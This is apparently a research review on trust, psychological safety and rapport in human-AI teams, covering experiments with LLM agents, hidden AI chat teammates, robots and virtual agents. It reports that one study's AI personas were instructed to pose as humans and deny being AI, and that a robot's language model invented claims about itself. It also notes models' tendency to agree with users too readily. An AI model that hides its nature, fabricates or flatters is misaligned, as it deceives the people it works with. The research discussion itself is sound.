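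These results are less independent than they look. One of the statements about using Vero's knowledge was "The AI teammate was more knowledgeable than myself and my teammates", which is close to being a question about competence. One of the acceptance questions asked how confident people were that Vero could complete tasks. Everyone answered all the questions in one sitting at the end, and the analysis did not include how often teams took Vero's suggestions or whether their answers improved. It is therefore better evidence of what people value in an AI teammate than of what helps them work with one.

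### Agents that make real mistakes

The AI teammates in these live experiments were people posing as AI. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 crowd workers use a real language-model agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, workers could edit the plan, correct the agent's actions, do both or do neither. Three of the tasks began with a flawed plan and three with a good one.

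After the planning stage, He and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Between 75 and 97 per cent judged correctly on tasks with good starting plans, depending on the task and the group, but only 3 to 27 per cent did on tasks with flawed ones. Most people trusted nearly every plan, and the researchers think this was because the flawed plans were clearly laid out and looked plausible.

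Involving people in planning or execution did not significantly change their trust in the agent. Whether it improved the results depended on whether the agent had made mistakes to fix. When planning a trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent. When setting an alarm, the agent's plan was already good, and letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95 to 75 per cent. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 56 per cent when people could intervene at both stages and 54 per cent when they could not intervene at all.

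People who generally trust automated systems more also reported much more trust in this agent (r = .70). But their tasks were no more likely to succeed (r = .007), and they were somewhat worse at judging whether an outcome was correct (r = −.17). He and colleagues did not manipulate this general tendency to trust, so other differences between people could be hiding an effect. Still, if the true correlation were as high as the .30 found in human teams, a sample of 248 would be very unlikely to show one near zero. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and indiscriminate trust would do less harm with an agent that is usually right.

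Repeated experience with an AI can teach people when to depend on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, an AI could buzz in and answer on its own unless its team had muted it, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. On other questions, the people agreed on a first answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with a confidence score and an explanation for each, and then gave a final answer. The study measured reliance by what players did in both cases rather than with a trust questionnaire.

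The people's first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4 per cent, and the final answers 81.7 per cent. These teams achieved synergy, because always picking the correct AI answer when at least one was correct would have scored 77.6 per cent.

Teams got no introduction to their AI teammates and knew them only by nicknames. They came to draft the agents roughly in order of how well the agents played, especially in the in-person tournament. The best predictor of whether a team muted an agent was its recent accuracy. In one game, an AI buzzed in early with "Willy Wonka" at 90 per cent confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. When AI teammates disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27 per cent of the time at first and 75 per cent later on.

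This fits the view that trust is a by-product of good work, since people relied on agents that had been right. But the players were quiz enthusiasts who could see within minutes whether an answer was correct, and the question writers wrote questions to exploit known weaknesses of AI. Dana, in the claims department, may not learn that a total was wrong until weeks after she has sent the report.

### Whether people use the AI at all

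The best argument that trust still matters is that most of these experiments assign people to work with an AI, whereas someone who distrusts an AI at work can often ignore it. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (2025) says, "Users need to trust technology in order to use it," though it admits that this simplifies how people decide. On this argument, trust matters more for whether people use an AI than for how well they use it. The loss from not using it can be large. In the 100-question example, a person who never looked at the AI's answers would have scored 70 instead of 85.

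Surveys give the argument some support. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports that, among 934 people, those who trusted generative AI more also used it more often, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, employment and internet experience. The link was moderate (a standardised coefficient of .31). Because the survey was conducted only once, it cannot show whether trust led to use or the reverse.

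Other surveys show that people often use AI without trusting it much. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth were regular users who were not willing to trust it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (2026) finds that Danes use generative AI more than Romanians do, although Romanians trust AI as much or slightly more. Differences in digital skills and in opportunities to use AI at work or in education fit this gap in use better than differences in trust do, but the data cannot separate these causes.

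Studies inside organisations suggest that people start using an AI before deciding whether to trust it. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), employees came to rely on a generative AI search tool for human resources questions by checking its answers, comparing them with other sources and using it repeatedly. The stakes limited how far they relied on it. "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer," one said. Responsibility also limited their reliance, since the company told staff they could use AI at their own risk.

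*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of a US state transport department through an eight-week trial of AI assistants. Average trust barely changed and worries about accuracy fell, yet people used the assistants less for charts, data and presentations, where mistakes matter more. They may have learned what the tools were good for, so a drop in use does not always mean that people have lost trust or that there is a problem.

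The quiz tournaments offer the clearest evidence that using an AI teammate too little can hurt a team's results. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of each decision to mute an AI with the best possible timing, which could be known only afterwards. Teams muted too early in 18 per cent of cases, by nearly ten questions in a game of twenty, and so lost correct answers that the AI would have given. One strong team muted so readily that it earned fewer points than if it had never muted. On questions where people could change their first answer after seeing the AI teammates' answers, they failed to adopt a correct answer in 3.9 per cent of opportunities and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7 per cent.

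But relying too much on AI also hurt teams. They muted their AI teammates too late in 73 per cent of cases, and eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting them than they would have by leaving them on. These comparisons are estimates, because Gor and colleagues could not know whether a person would have answered correctly when an AI buzzed in early and got it wrong.

A team that silences an AI after a few bad answers might well benefit from trusting it more, but the trust it lacks is cognitive. For staff who start with low trust, the transport study suggests showing them verified uses, demonstrating how a person reviews the output, and letting them practise where little is at stake. All of these help people find out how good the AI is. A friendlier manner might also persuade a reluctant colleague to try it, since warmth added a little to people's acceptance of Vero. To find out whether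 a friendlier manner helps the work, researchers would need to randomly vary an AI's manner among staff who are free to ignore it, then record who keeps using it and how good their work is.

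## Supportive and contrarian AI teammates in three-person groups

In a study published in December 2025, researchers varied an AI teammate's manner and scored the work. They placed 905 people in 572 three-person groups, which discussed a task by text chat for ten minutes. In 438 of the groups, one or two members were AI agents, and the researchers did not tell the human members.

There were six kinds of three-member group. One had three people. Two had two people and one AI, which was either supportive or contrarian. The other three had one person and two AIs, which were both supportive, both contrarian, or one of each.

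### How the experiment worked

Both personas had to write like a person, in messages of up to twenty words with some spelling mistakes, and deny being an AI if asked. The supportive persona also had to praise suggestions ("Good idea"), thank people, ask what others thought and disagree gently. The contrarian persona had to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt any consensus, be blunt, and sometimes sound annoyed or indifferent ("whatever"). The researchers describe both personas as constructive, but the contrarian instructions combine disagreement with rudeness, so an effect of this persona could come from either.

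The researchers also controlled when the AIs posted. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, which works out to about a dozen messages in ten minutes. If two AIs were due to post at the same moment, one waited ten seconds. An AI that had posted three times in a row had to wait until another member wrote something. In a separate pilot, 15 people rated AIs on this schedule 5.43 out of 7 for how human they seemed.

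Each group did one of three tasks. In the ranking task, members imagined that their plane had crashed in snowbound woods and ranked twelve salvaged items by survival value. In the ethical task, they decided how a self-driving car with one passenger should respond to ten pedestrians in its path. In the creative task, they invented the plot of a film about the first artificial general intelligence. Only the ranking task had a standard answer, which was a ranking published by experts.

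Participants did the task alone, discussed it with their group, then did it alone again. Each person's gain was the change between the two solo attempts. For the ranking task, this was how much closer the second list was to the experts' list. For the other tasks, two trained raters scored the written answers. The same raters read the chats and scored each from 1 to 5 on how well members shared ideas, engaged with one another and moved towards a conclusion. They did not know which groups included an AI, and their total scores for the chats agreed well (.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). At the end, participants filled in Edmondson's psychological safety scale.

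### Effects on safety, discussion and individual work

Compared with all-human groups, groups with one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on psychological safety and 0.86 lower on discussion quality. Groups with one supportive AI scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on discussion quality, and their psychological safety did not differ significantly.

The paper presents these three figures as general effects, but they describe only the groups that wrote film plots, because the statistical model uses the film task as its baseline. The model also gives effects for the other two tasks, and those for the contrarian AI are quite different.

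| Difference from all-human groups, in SD | Film plot | Car dilemma | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Safety, one supportive AI | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Discussion quality, one contrarian AI | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Discussion quality, one supportive AI | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Individual gain, one contrarian AI | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
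| Individual gain, one supportive AI | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |

Groups with a supportive AI had better-rated discussions on every task. One contrarian AI did clear harm only in the film groups. After correction for multiple comparisons, it is unclear whether its effect differs between tasks, but there is little evidence that the harm is general. Two contrarian AIs had a more consistent effect. The one person in those groups scored 0.88 lower on feeling safe than people in all-human groups on the film task, and about 0.6 lower on the other two tasks.

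Part of the fall in discussion quality may come from how it was scored. The raters' guide gave the lowest engagement mark to groups whose members ignored or dismissed ideas, and the contrarian AI was instructed to dismiss them. The raters did not know which members were AIs, so they presumably counted the AI's messages like anyone else's. The same rule may have raised the scores of groups with the supportive AI, because it encouraged others and asked them questions.

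The fall in safety was also smaller than "0.67 standard deviations" may suggest. In the film groups, the median safety score was 35 out of 49 with one contrarian AI, an average of 5 out of 7 per statement, and about 40 with a supportive AI. Most people still thought the group fairly safe after ten minutes with a rude teammate. As with the trust scores in Georganta and Ulfert's experiments, the results cannot show what happens when safety is very low.

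People in the film groups who felt less safe because of a contrarian AI did not write noticeably worse plots afterwards (−0.03). This is weaker evidence against the value of safety than it looks. If the .47 correlation Edmondson found between safety and performance were entirely causal and held here, a 0.67 drop in safety would lower performance by about 0.31, which is within the margin of error around −0.03. The groups also had only ten minutes together, and Edmondson thought such beliefs need shared history.

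### What the AI's wording did not explain

The researchers next tested whether the AI's word choice accounted for its effects. They used software that counts words in categories such as positive emotion and conflict, and found that the two personas wrote differently. They then ran a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a measured step (here, the wording) from the part that does not. This analysis compared contrarian AIs with supportive ones and left out the all-human groups.

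Having only contrarian rather than only supportive AIs lowered safety by about 0.65. Wording accounted for 0.09 of that, which could easily be zero, and only conflict words made a detectable difference (0.06). The contrarian AIs' lack of positive words accounted for a 0.42 loss in discussion quality, but other differences in wording partly offset this. Wording as a whole accounted for a loss of 0.25, leaving 0.89 unexplained.

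The researchers suggest that people may have reacted to things the software did not measure, such as the timing of messages or the surprise of meeting an unfriendly teammate. A simpler possibility is that counting words misses the effect of a message. Someone who reads "Not convinced" learns that their idea has failed, even though the phrase contains no hostile word. The researchers also did not assign the differences in wording at random, so even the parts the analysis did explain may reflect something else about those conversations. The analysis covers only safety and discussion quality, so it does not show whether feeling safe affected how much anyone learned.

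### Why people learned more on the ranking task

On the ranking task, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. This was the largest effect on individual work in the experiment. The contrarian persona also made people feel less safe.

In the ranking task, neither how safe people felt nor how highly their discussions were rated was a good guide to how much they improved. Of the six kinds of group, people with one contrarian AI improved most, although they felt 0.31 less safe than people in all-human groups, who improved least. People with two contrarian AIs felt least safe and came fourth for improvement. Groups with one supportive AI had discussions rated 0.77 higher than groups with one contrarian AI, but their members improved by 0.46 less, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction.

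The main result, a gap of 0.85, is unlikely to be due to chance. It is nearly five times its standard error and remains significant after correction for all fifteen comparisons on the task. All five kinds of group with an AI improved more than the all-human groups, by between 0.39 and 0.85, but these gaps are all too large if the all-human groups did poorly on this task by chance. The evidence that a contrarian AI helps more than a supportive one is also weak, since the only other significant gain over all-human groups was for people with two supportive AIs (0.62).

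The type of task may matter more than the persona. A survival ranking can be more or less correct, so a teammate who knows the answer can help. The expert ranking in this experiment comes from a 1987 textbook on group work, and a language model may well have learned the reasoning behind it from its training text. In that case, people improved because the AI gave them correct information, such as the fact that a lighter without fluid still makes a spark. That would explain why supportive AIs also seemed to help, and why there was no similar improvement with film plots or the car dilemma, where the AI had no correct answer to pass on.

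The researchers prefer a third explanation, that dissent was useful. Earlier research on human groups found that disagreement can improve problem-solving, particularly when a solution can be shown to be right. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), a companion paper, gives this some support. Contrarian agents strengthened the connections people made between claims and evidence, while supportive ones helped groups combine ideas and agree. However, if disagreement caused the benefit, two contrarian AIs should have helped at least as much as one, but the estimated effect of two was about half as large (0.43). Perhaps a lone person facing two critics has nobody to work the problem out with.

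*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), another companion paper, reports that most of the challenges in these conversations came from the AIs. A contrarian AI therefore added dissent to the group without clearly making the people more willing to dissent. If an AI asks the questions, a group may get some of the benefit that Edmondson attributed to psychological safety even if its members feel no safer.

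The present design can't separate the effects of the AI's knowledge, dissent and tone, because the three vary together or not at all. Researchers could distinguish knowledge from dissent by giving the contrarian AI wrong information on some items and seeing which way people's second rankings moved. To isolate the effect of tone, they could also test a version that disagrees politely.

### What people thought they were talking to

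The experiment's main limit is that participants did not know that any teammate was an AI. At the end, they were asked whether each teammate was human or AI, and could answer "not sure". They labelled the AI teammates as AI 31 per cent of the time and as human 52 per cent, and were unsure in the rest. They also labelled human teammates as AI 28 per cent of the time, so their suspicions were barely better than guesses.

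The experiment therefore shows how people react to a friendly or rude stranger in a chat. A worker who knows that a blunt remark came from software may shrug it off more easily or resent it more. Dana knows which member of her team is the agent, so the results do not transfer directly to her.

The researchers argue that awareness makes little difference, because the effects held after they controlled for how well each person had told AIs from humans. That analysis is sound, but spotting an AI or guessing correctly is different from being told at the start. A further check, comparing people who were good and bad at spotting AIs, looks faulty. The paper reports the same 38.8-point gap in safety between supportive and contrarian groups for all three tasks and for both good and bad spotters. The scale runs only from 7 to 49, and the average person scored about 38.8, so the figure seems to be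 an average reported as a difference.

### Robots that admitted mistakes

Older experiments with robots avoid this problem because people could see that their teammate was a machine. In *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (2018), Sebo, Traeger and colleagues had 35 teams of three people play a railway-building game with a small humanoid robot called Echo. Each player built one section of track on a tablet, and the team won a round only if all four sections were complete. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including Echo, failed exactly twice in thirty rounds. To make failure embarrassing, they told participants that children played the game easily.

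After each round, Echo made a neutral comment to half of the teams, such as a count of the rounds completed. To the other half, it made what the researchers call vulnerable comments, in which it told jokes and personal stories and admitted its errors, for example by saying "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round."

People whose Echo was vulnerable explained their own mistakes to the team more often than people with the neutral Echo (in 71 per cent of cases, against 51 per cent). They also consoled teammates more often (20 against 13 per cent), laughed together more often (31 against 19 per cent) and found Echo warmer. But they were no more likely to admit that they had failed, which people did 87 per cent of the time in both conditions, leaving little room for improvement. Their scores on Edmondson's scale hardly differed either (5.62 and 5.53 out of 7). Sebo and colleagues suggest that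 a questionnaire designed for established work teams may not suit strangers.

The evidence for differences in behaviour is weaker than it looks. Three of the sixteen behaviours differed significantly, but each only just reached the usual threshold. With sixteen comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. None of the three would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

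Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, used the same game with 51 teams and added a third version of the robot, which stayed silent at the end of each round. People talked for 254 seconds on average with the vulnerable robot, 124 seconds with the neutral one and 120 with the silent one. Nearly all the extra talk was between people. Those with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun, though no more supportive. People shared talking time more equally with the vulnerable or neutral robot than with the silent one.

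This is good evidence that a machine's manner can change how people treat one another, even when everybody knows it is a machine. The 2018 experiment could not test whether it also changes how well a team performs, because the game was rigged so that every team completed 22 of the 30 rounds. Sebo and colleagues expected better talk to lead to better performance, but left that question to later research. More conversation might help a team find its errors, or it might only make the half-hour more pleasant.

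### Disagreement from a known AI

A more recent experiment combined dissent with messages that everyone knew came from an AI. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 24 Korean groups of four discuss whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. Three members of each group played seniors and had reasons to prefer the safe option. The fourth played a junior, had reasons to prefer a bold option, and believed that the seniors would decide on the junior's bonus.

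Each group made one choice without the AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI asked a polite question that challenged the majority after every eight messages. It first acknowledged the others' view, a much gentler style than the contrarian persona's. Juniors felt about as safe with this AI as without it (a difference of 0.01 on a seven-point scale). They also felt less pushed aside and were 1.17 points more satisfied with the decision.

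In the other half, juniors could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The researchers expected this to protect the juniors, but juniors' psychological safety fell by 1.40 points, and they felt more pushed aside. Some had hoped their ideas would carry more weight coming from the AI, but saw that the seniors ignored those ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

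So dissent from an AI does not have to make people feel unsafe, at least if the AI is polite and people know it is an AI. But the comparison with the hidden contrarian AI is loose, because the two experiments differ in tone, disclosure and the members' roles, and only twelve juniors encountered each version of Lee and colleagues' AI. The senior's remark also suggests a drawback of disclosure, since an AI that people feel free to ignore will not upset them much or correct many of their mistakes.

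We don't know whether the polite AI improved the decisions, because neither choice had a right answer. Juniors enjoyed the process more, but the groups still chose the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time.

### Admitting things to an AI, and challenging it

People who do not fear an AI's opinion should find it easier to ask it for help, admit mistakes to it and tell it that it is wrong.

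The evidence is strongest on asking for help. People interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) felt less pressure turning to an AI than to other people. One said that asking a person is embarrassing and feels like owing a favour. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), participants often put off asking for help, and some asked too late to finish their task. Twenty said they would feel comfortable asking a robot, but only eight said so about a person. Several mentioned being judged. The researchers conclude that designers should not try to make such robots look human, since people find them easy to ask because they are machines.

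These are statements about feelings and intentions, and people may act differently when the help is real. None of these studies had people make a real mistake and then compared how many admitted it to an AI with how many admitted it to a colleague. The robot game came closest, but its players admitted mistakes to three teammates at once.

Even if people admit mistakes more readily to an AI, the team may not benefit. Dana could ask the agent to help her correct the claims she counted twice, and her colleagues would never learn that the spreadsheet makes that error easy to make. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) suggests this could happen, since it found that using AI for work tasks makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for help.

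The evidence on challenging an AI is mixed. In a workshop described in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), participants discussed material that an AI had produced from their own contributions. They found it easier to criticise than a colleague's work because nobody's feelings were at stake. The system had instructions to bring in surprising facts, and participants said its results felt "a bit off", which also gave them room to disagree and sometimes made them laugh.

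In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote questions on which the AI's advice would be wrong and let people skip them. People without AI sometimes skipped questions, but people with AI almost never did, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. People with AI answered more questions, were right about a third as often as people without it, and were nearly twice as confident.

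Nobody in that experiment had to admit ignorance to a boss or a rival, so a lack of psychological safety probably doesn't explain the change. More likely, a fluent answer made people feel they knew enough. When the researchers used money to reward correct answers and penalise wrong ones, people asked for the AI's advice less, followed it less and admitted more often that they did not know, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

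## Agents that try to build rapport through talk and consideration

Designers who want people to feel at ease with an agent over time give it techniques that people use to get to know one another.

Small talk is the most familiar of these. Bickmore and Cassell write in *Relational Agents* that it gives strangers an easy way into a conversation, shows them what they have in common, and lets them agree with each other before anyone raises a delicate subject. An agent can also use self-disclosure, telling the person something about itself, because people tend to answer a personal remark with one of their own. *Rapport-Driven Virtual Agent* (2024) explains that designers also use praise to keep a person talking and stories to build trust. An agent can match its partner's wording, posture or nods, or refer to something the two have done together, as when Dana's agent brings up the column nobody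 understands.

Some of these techniques suit a machine better than others. For example, an agent that mentions last month's report may have a record of it, but it is making up a feeling if it says it is nervous.

### An estate agent and a listener

Bickmore and Cassell's 2001 paper describes REA, a life-sized animated estate agent on a projection screen. The program kept a running score of its closeness to the client, and each topic required a minimum score. Small talk raised the score. For example, before asking what a client could afford, REA would remark that Boston had become more expensive, which added closeness and steered the conversation towards money.

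Eighteen people, mostly students, told REA, a virtual estate agent, what kind of home they wanted and viewed two virtual apartments. A hidden operator controlled REA using scripts that followed the program's choices. One version of REA talked only about business, and the other also made small talk. The second apartment cost 50 per cent more than the person had said they could pay, and the researchers recorded how close to that price each person was willing to go.

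Small talk raised trust among extroverts but had essentially no effect on introverts. People who often took the initiative in the conversation felt more engaged when REA made small talk, while quieter people felt more engaged when it did not. Small talk had no significant effect on what people would pay, but with only eighteen people, the study could have detected only a very large difference. A higher offer would also have benefited the seller rather than the client, so the price measured persuasion more than collaboration.

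In *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007) tested the Rapport Agent, a virtual listener that tracks a speaker's tone of voice, head movements and posture and quickly responds with signals of attention such as nods. They examined whether frequent positive signals are enough to create rapport or whether the signals must respond to what the speaker has just done, and found that the timing mattered. The agent created rapport as well as human listeners did. Related work on the agent found that people also spoke more fluently to it. But the agent only had to listen, so these experiments do not show whether rapport improves work on a shared task.

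### Rapport and learning

The claim that rapport improves results rests partly on research about learning. In *Rapport in Agents* (2026), ArticuLab, Justine Cassell's research group, says that rapport between people can lead to more learning and better negotiated deals, and that such findings carry over to agents. The studies it cites include Sinha and Cassell's 2015 work on rapport and learning among students. The group has also used hour-long recordings of teenagers tutoring each other. Raters watched these in 30-second slices, in shuffled order, and scored the rapport in each.

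Recordings like these might show that pairs with more rapport learn more, but a pair may also get on better because the lesson is going well. Both partners were also human, so claims about agents need separate evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from Tinker, a virtual museum guide that used a short scripted conversation to build rapport. *Field Trial Analysis of Socially Aware Robot Assistant* (Pecune, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that this made visitors more engaged, and that they remembered more about the exhibits as a result. Rapport may well help when the result depends on a person's willingness to pay attention. Another character, the interviewer Ellie, was designed to encourage people to disclose information. Of the people who talked to its autonomous version, 75.8 per cent agreed that they were comfortable sharing information with it, but this does not measure how well they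 did on a task.

People can also work less hard for an agent they feel more rapport with. The research network CPS-VO lists the abstract of an experiment in which virtual fitness trainers gave people either positive or negative messages. People felt more rapport with the positive trainers and said they had put in more effort for them, but their heart rates showed that they had worked harder for the negative ones. People might quit a harsh trainer over several weeks, but the result suggests that what people say about their own effort can be a misleading way to judge an agent.

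### How SARA chose what to say

Cassell's group also used the tutoring recordings to build SARA, the Socially-Aware Robot Assistant, an animated character that recommended sessions and contacts to people at conferences. *Socially-Aware Animated Intelligent Personal Assistant Agent* (Matsuyama, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2016) explains that rapport was meant to put people at ease so that they would reveal more about themselves, which SARA could use to make better recommendations. The system worked in five steps.

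1. A camera and microphone recorded the user. Software turned the speech into text and measured such things as pitch, loudness, gaze and smiles.
2. A classifier labelled the user's conversational move, for instance as self-disclosure, praise, a reference to shared experience, or a breach of social norms such as teasing. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time.
3. Another program estimated the current level of rapport. From the tutoring recordings, it had learned which sequences of smiles, glances and conversational moves tend to come before high or low rapport.
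4. One module chose the next step in the task, such as asking about the user's goals. A second module chose the manner, using the rapport estimate, the user's last move and SARA's own recent moves. Teasing, for example, required high rapport.
5. The system filled in a sentence template that fitted both choices, then added gestures, gaze and nods.

In one conversation at a World Economic Forum meeting in China, SARA opened by saying it was "a little nervous" because this was its first time there, and asked whether it was the user's first time too. It was, and when SARA said it found the event overwhelming, the user admitted there was a lot going on. SARA asked about the user's goals only after this. The user wanted to meet people interested in technology for education, and after another question about the user's work, SARA suggested someone.

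Pecune and colleagues studied a later version of SARA at a large conference, where 69 people talked to it for about five minutes each and received 203 recommendations in total. Raters scored the rapport from videos. The researchers found no evidence that good recommendations increased rapport or that people with more rapport accepted more recommendations. Rapport averaged 4.21 out of 7, differed little between people and was slightly more likely to fall than rise during a conversation.

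The trial could easily have missed a real link. A study of 69 people has about a 70 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .30, the figure that de Jong and colleagues found for trust in human teams. The narrow spread of rapport scores would also have weakened any correlation the trial measured. The trial had no version of SARA without rapport-building for comparison, and a human operator approved each step of the task. The social module changed only the style of SARA's sentences, not what it recommended.

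Rapport did correlate with simpler features of the conversation. It was lower when SARA answered slowly (a correlation of −.34) and when SARA talked much more than the other person (−.50). A faster, less talkative assistant might therefore have built as much rapport as one with better icebreakers.

### Small talk from a robot arm

SARA relied on templates, whereas a language model can chat about almost anything. But ArticuLab warns that models without social training tend to agree with users too readily and to aim for short-term results instead of a relationship. One early attempt to address this, Doll and Si's *Rapport Development in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks*, concerns an AI tutor that infers students' intentions and emotions to build rapport, but its published abstract gives no sample, design or results.

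Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025), in *See You Later, Alligator*, tested small talk from an industrial robot arm. They randomly assigned 58 people to one of two versions of the robot and had them assemble a structure from plastic pipes. In both versions, people asked aloud for certain pipes, and the arm confirmed the request and fetched the pipes. In the social version, the language model GPT-4o also chatted with them, partly about interests they had listed beforehand, such as travel or music.

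All 29 people in the social group answered the robot, and 17 asked it questions. They rated their rapport with it about 2.5 standard deviations higher than the other group did. That is a very large difference, but the other group's robot only confirmed orders, which gave people little to feel rapport with.

The social group also took longer to finish, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. They spent no more time working, so the extra time was idle, and some of it was probably spent chatting. They were not significantly more eager to work with the robot again. Pineda and colleagues did not score the finished structures, so the small talk may have improved or worsened their quality. The delay might shrink as the novelty wears off, since several people said the robot's chat had surprised them.

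Some people kept talking out of politeness. "I feel bad stopping it since the task was done," one said. The model also made things up. When someone asked whether it was the robot they had seen in a nearby building, it said it probably was. This is harmless on a pipe-building task, but if Dana's agent did the same, that would be a reason to check its figures.

### A box, an avatar and a humanoid

An agent's body might also make people treat it more like a partner. For *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks* (2026), Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues built an escape room in which teams of three had 25 minutes to solve four puzzles. They ran 77 sessions with 174 students. Some teams had three people, and others had two people and GPT-4. GPT-4 spoke through a plain computer box, an on-screen avatar or Abel, a realistic humanoid robot. It had the same voice and the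 same instruction to be kind and cooperative in all three forms, and neither the avatar nor Abel used gestures or facial expressions.

| | Three people | Two people and box | Two people and avatar | Two people and Abel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 16 | 23 | 18 |
| Escaped in time | 85% | 69% | 57% | 78% |
| Average errors per completed puzzle | 7.30 | 4.68 | 4.33 | 2.44 |
| Words per message to the AI | – | 10.5 | 13.5 | 18.7 |

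People's messages to Abel were longer and used its name more often, though not always kindly ("Abel please shut up"). The researchers read this as a sign that people treated Abel less as a tool and more as a teammate. But ratings of how human-like the AI seemed did not differ significantly between the three forms, so the bodies may not have changed people's impressions much.

With so few teams, the differences in escape rates could be due to chance. The clearest effect was on the first puzzle, a word game. Teams with an AI solved it in 249 seconds on average, compared with 400 for all-human teams, which more likely reflects the language model's skill with words than any feeling towards it. Teams with an AI also made about half as many errors as all-human teams (3.78 against 7.30), but they escaped less often.

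Cominelli and colleagues also asked people how connected their team had felt. Each extra point on that rating was associated with finishing 67 seconds sooner and making 3.4 fewer errors. But people answered after the game, when they knew whether they had escaped, so the result may have influenced their ratings. The rating also covered the whole team, not the AI in particular. The analysis counted each team's result once for every human member, which may make the link look more certain than it is.

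### A considerate partner that never chats

An agent can be considerate without talking. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which they and an AI collected moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each player could see which target the other was chasing, and a target vanished once either caught it. Each person played three-minute rounds with two of five AI agents, with few targets on the screen and with many, in either order, and chose a favourite agent for each number of targets.

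| Agent | How it played | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Maximised its own points and ignored the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left alone any target the person was about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Also stayed in the other half of the screen | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but slowed to the person's pace | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the cheapest targets | 67% | 44% |

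People clearly disliked the selfish agent. They also scored worst alongside it, although it scored more than any other agent. The team's total score was about the same with Omit as with Ignorant. Teams with Omit scored slightly higher when there were many targets, though the difference was not statistically significant, and slightly lower when there were few.

Omit's consideration did not lower the team's score because it also avoided wasted effort. Only one of two players chasing the same target can catch it, so when Omit stayed out of the way, the person gained points that made up for the ones the agent gave up. Dana's agent would be considerate in the same way if it never edited the rows she was working on. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that teams do better when people and AI divide the labour. Where the team's score matters most, Mayer and colleagues recommend only Ignorant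 and Omit, which suggests that the more self-effacing agents lowered the score.

The agents followed fixed rules and did not use language models. The game lasted three minutes, which is little time for a relationship to form. Mayer and colleagues measured which partner people preferred and whether they felt like a team. Both are close to rapport but not the same as it.

### Whether rapport comes before good results

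Researchers can randomly assign people to an agent that makes small talk but not to a feeling of rapport, and any technique that raises rapport may also change something else, such as how long the work takes. Pineda and colleagues randomised small talk and found that it slowed the work, but they did not score the work's quality. Cominelli and colleagues and Mayer and colleagues scored the results, but neither experiment varied how warmly the AI talked. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), where people made advertisements, social messages were associated with less favourable ratings of the ads in human-AI teams than in all-human ones, but this is only a correlation.

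The evidence that rapport is merely a by-product of success is no stronger. The SARA trial, which was small, did not show that people who got good recommendations warmed to the agent. Players did not prefer the agents with which they scored most. They cared more about whether the AI's score was close to their own and, when targets were scarce, whether it took the ones they were chasing.

Tinker remains the best evidence that building rapport can improve a result, but that result was how much visitors remembered, not something a person and an AI made together.

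## Empathic replies, and how people feel when they work with AI

An AI system can change how people feel about their work even if it wasn't designed to be kind. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 of its professionals each spent a day developing new product ideas, some with AI and some without.

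### A day of product development

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who worked together online. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. They wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal, knowing that their unit's heads would see the best proposals. Experts who did not know which proposals had involved AI scored them from 1 to 10 for quality.

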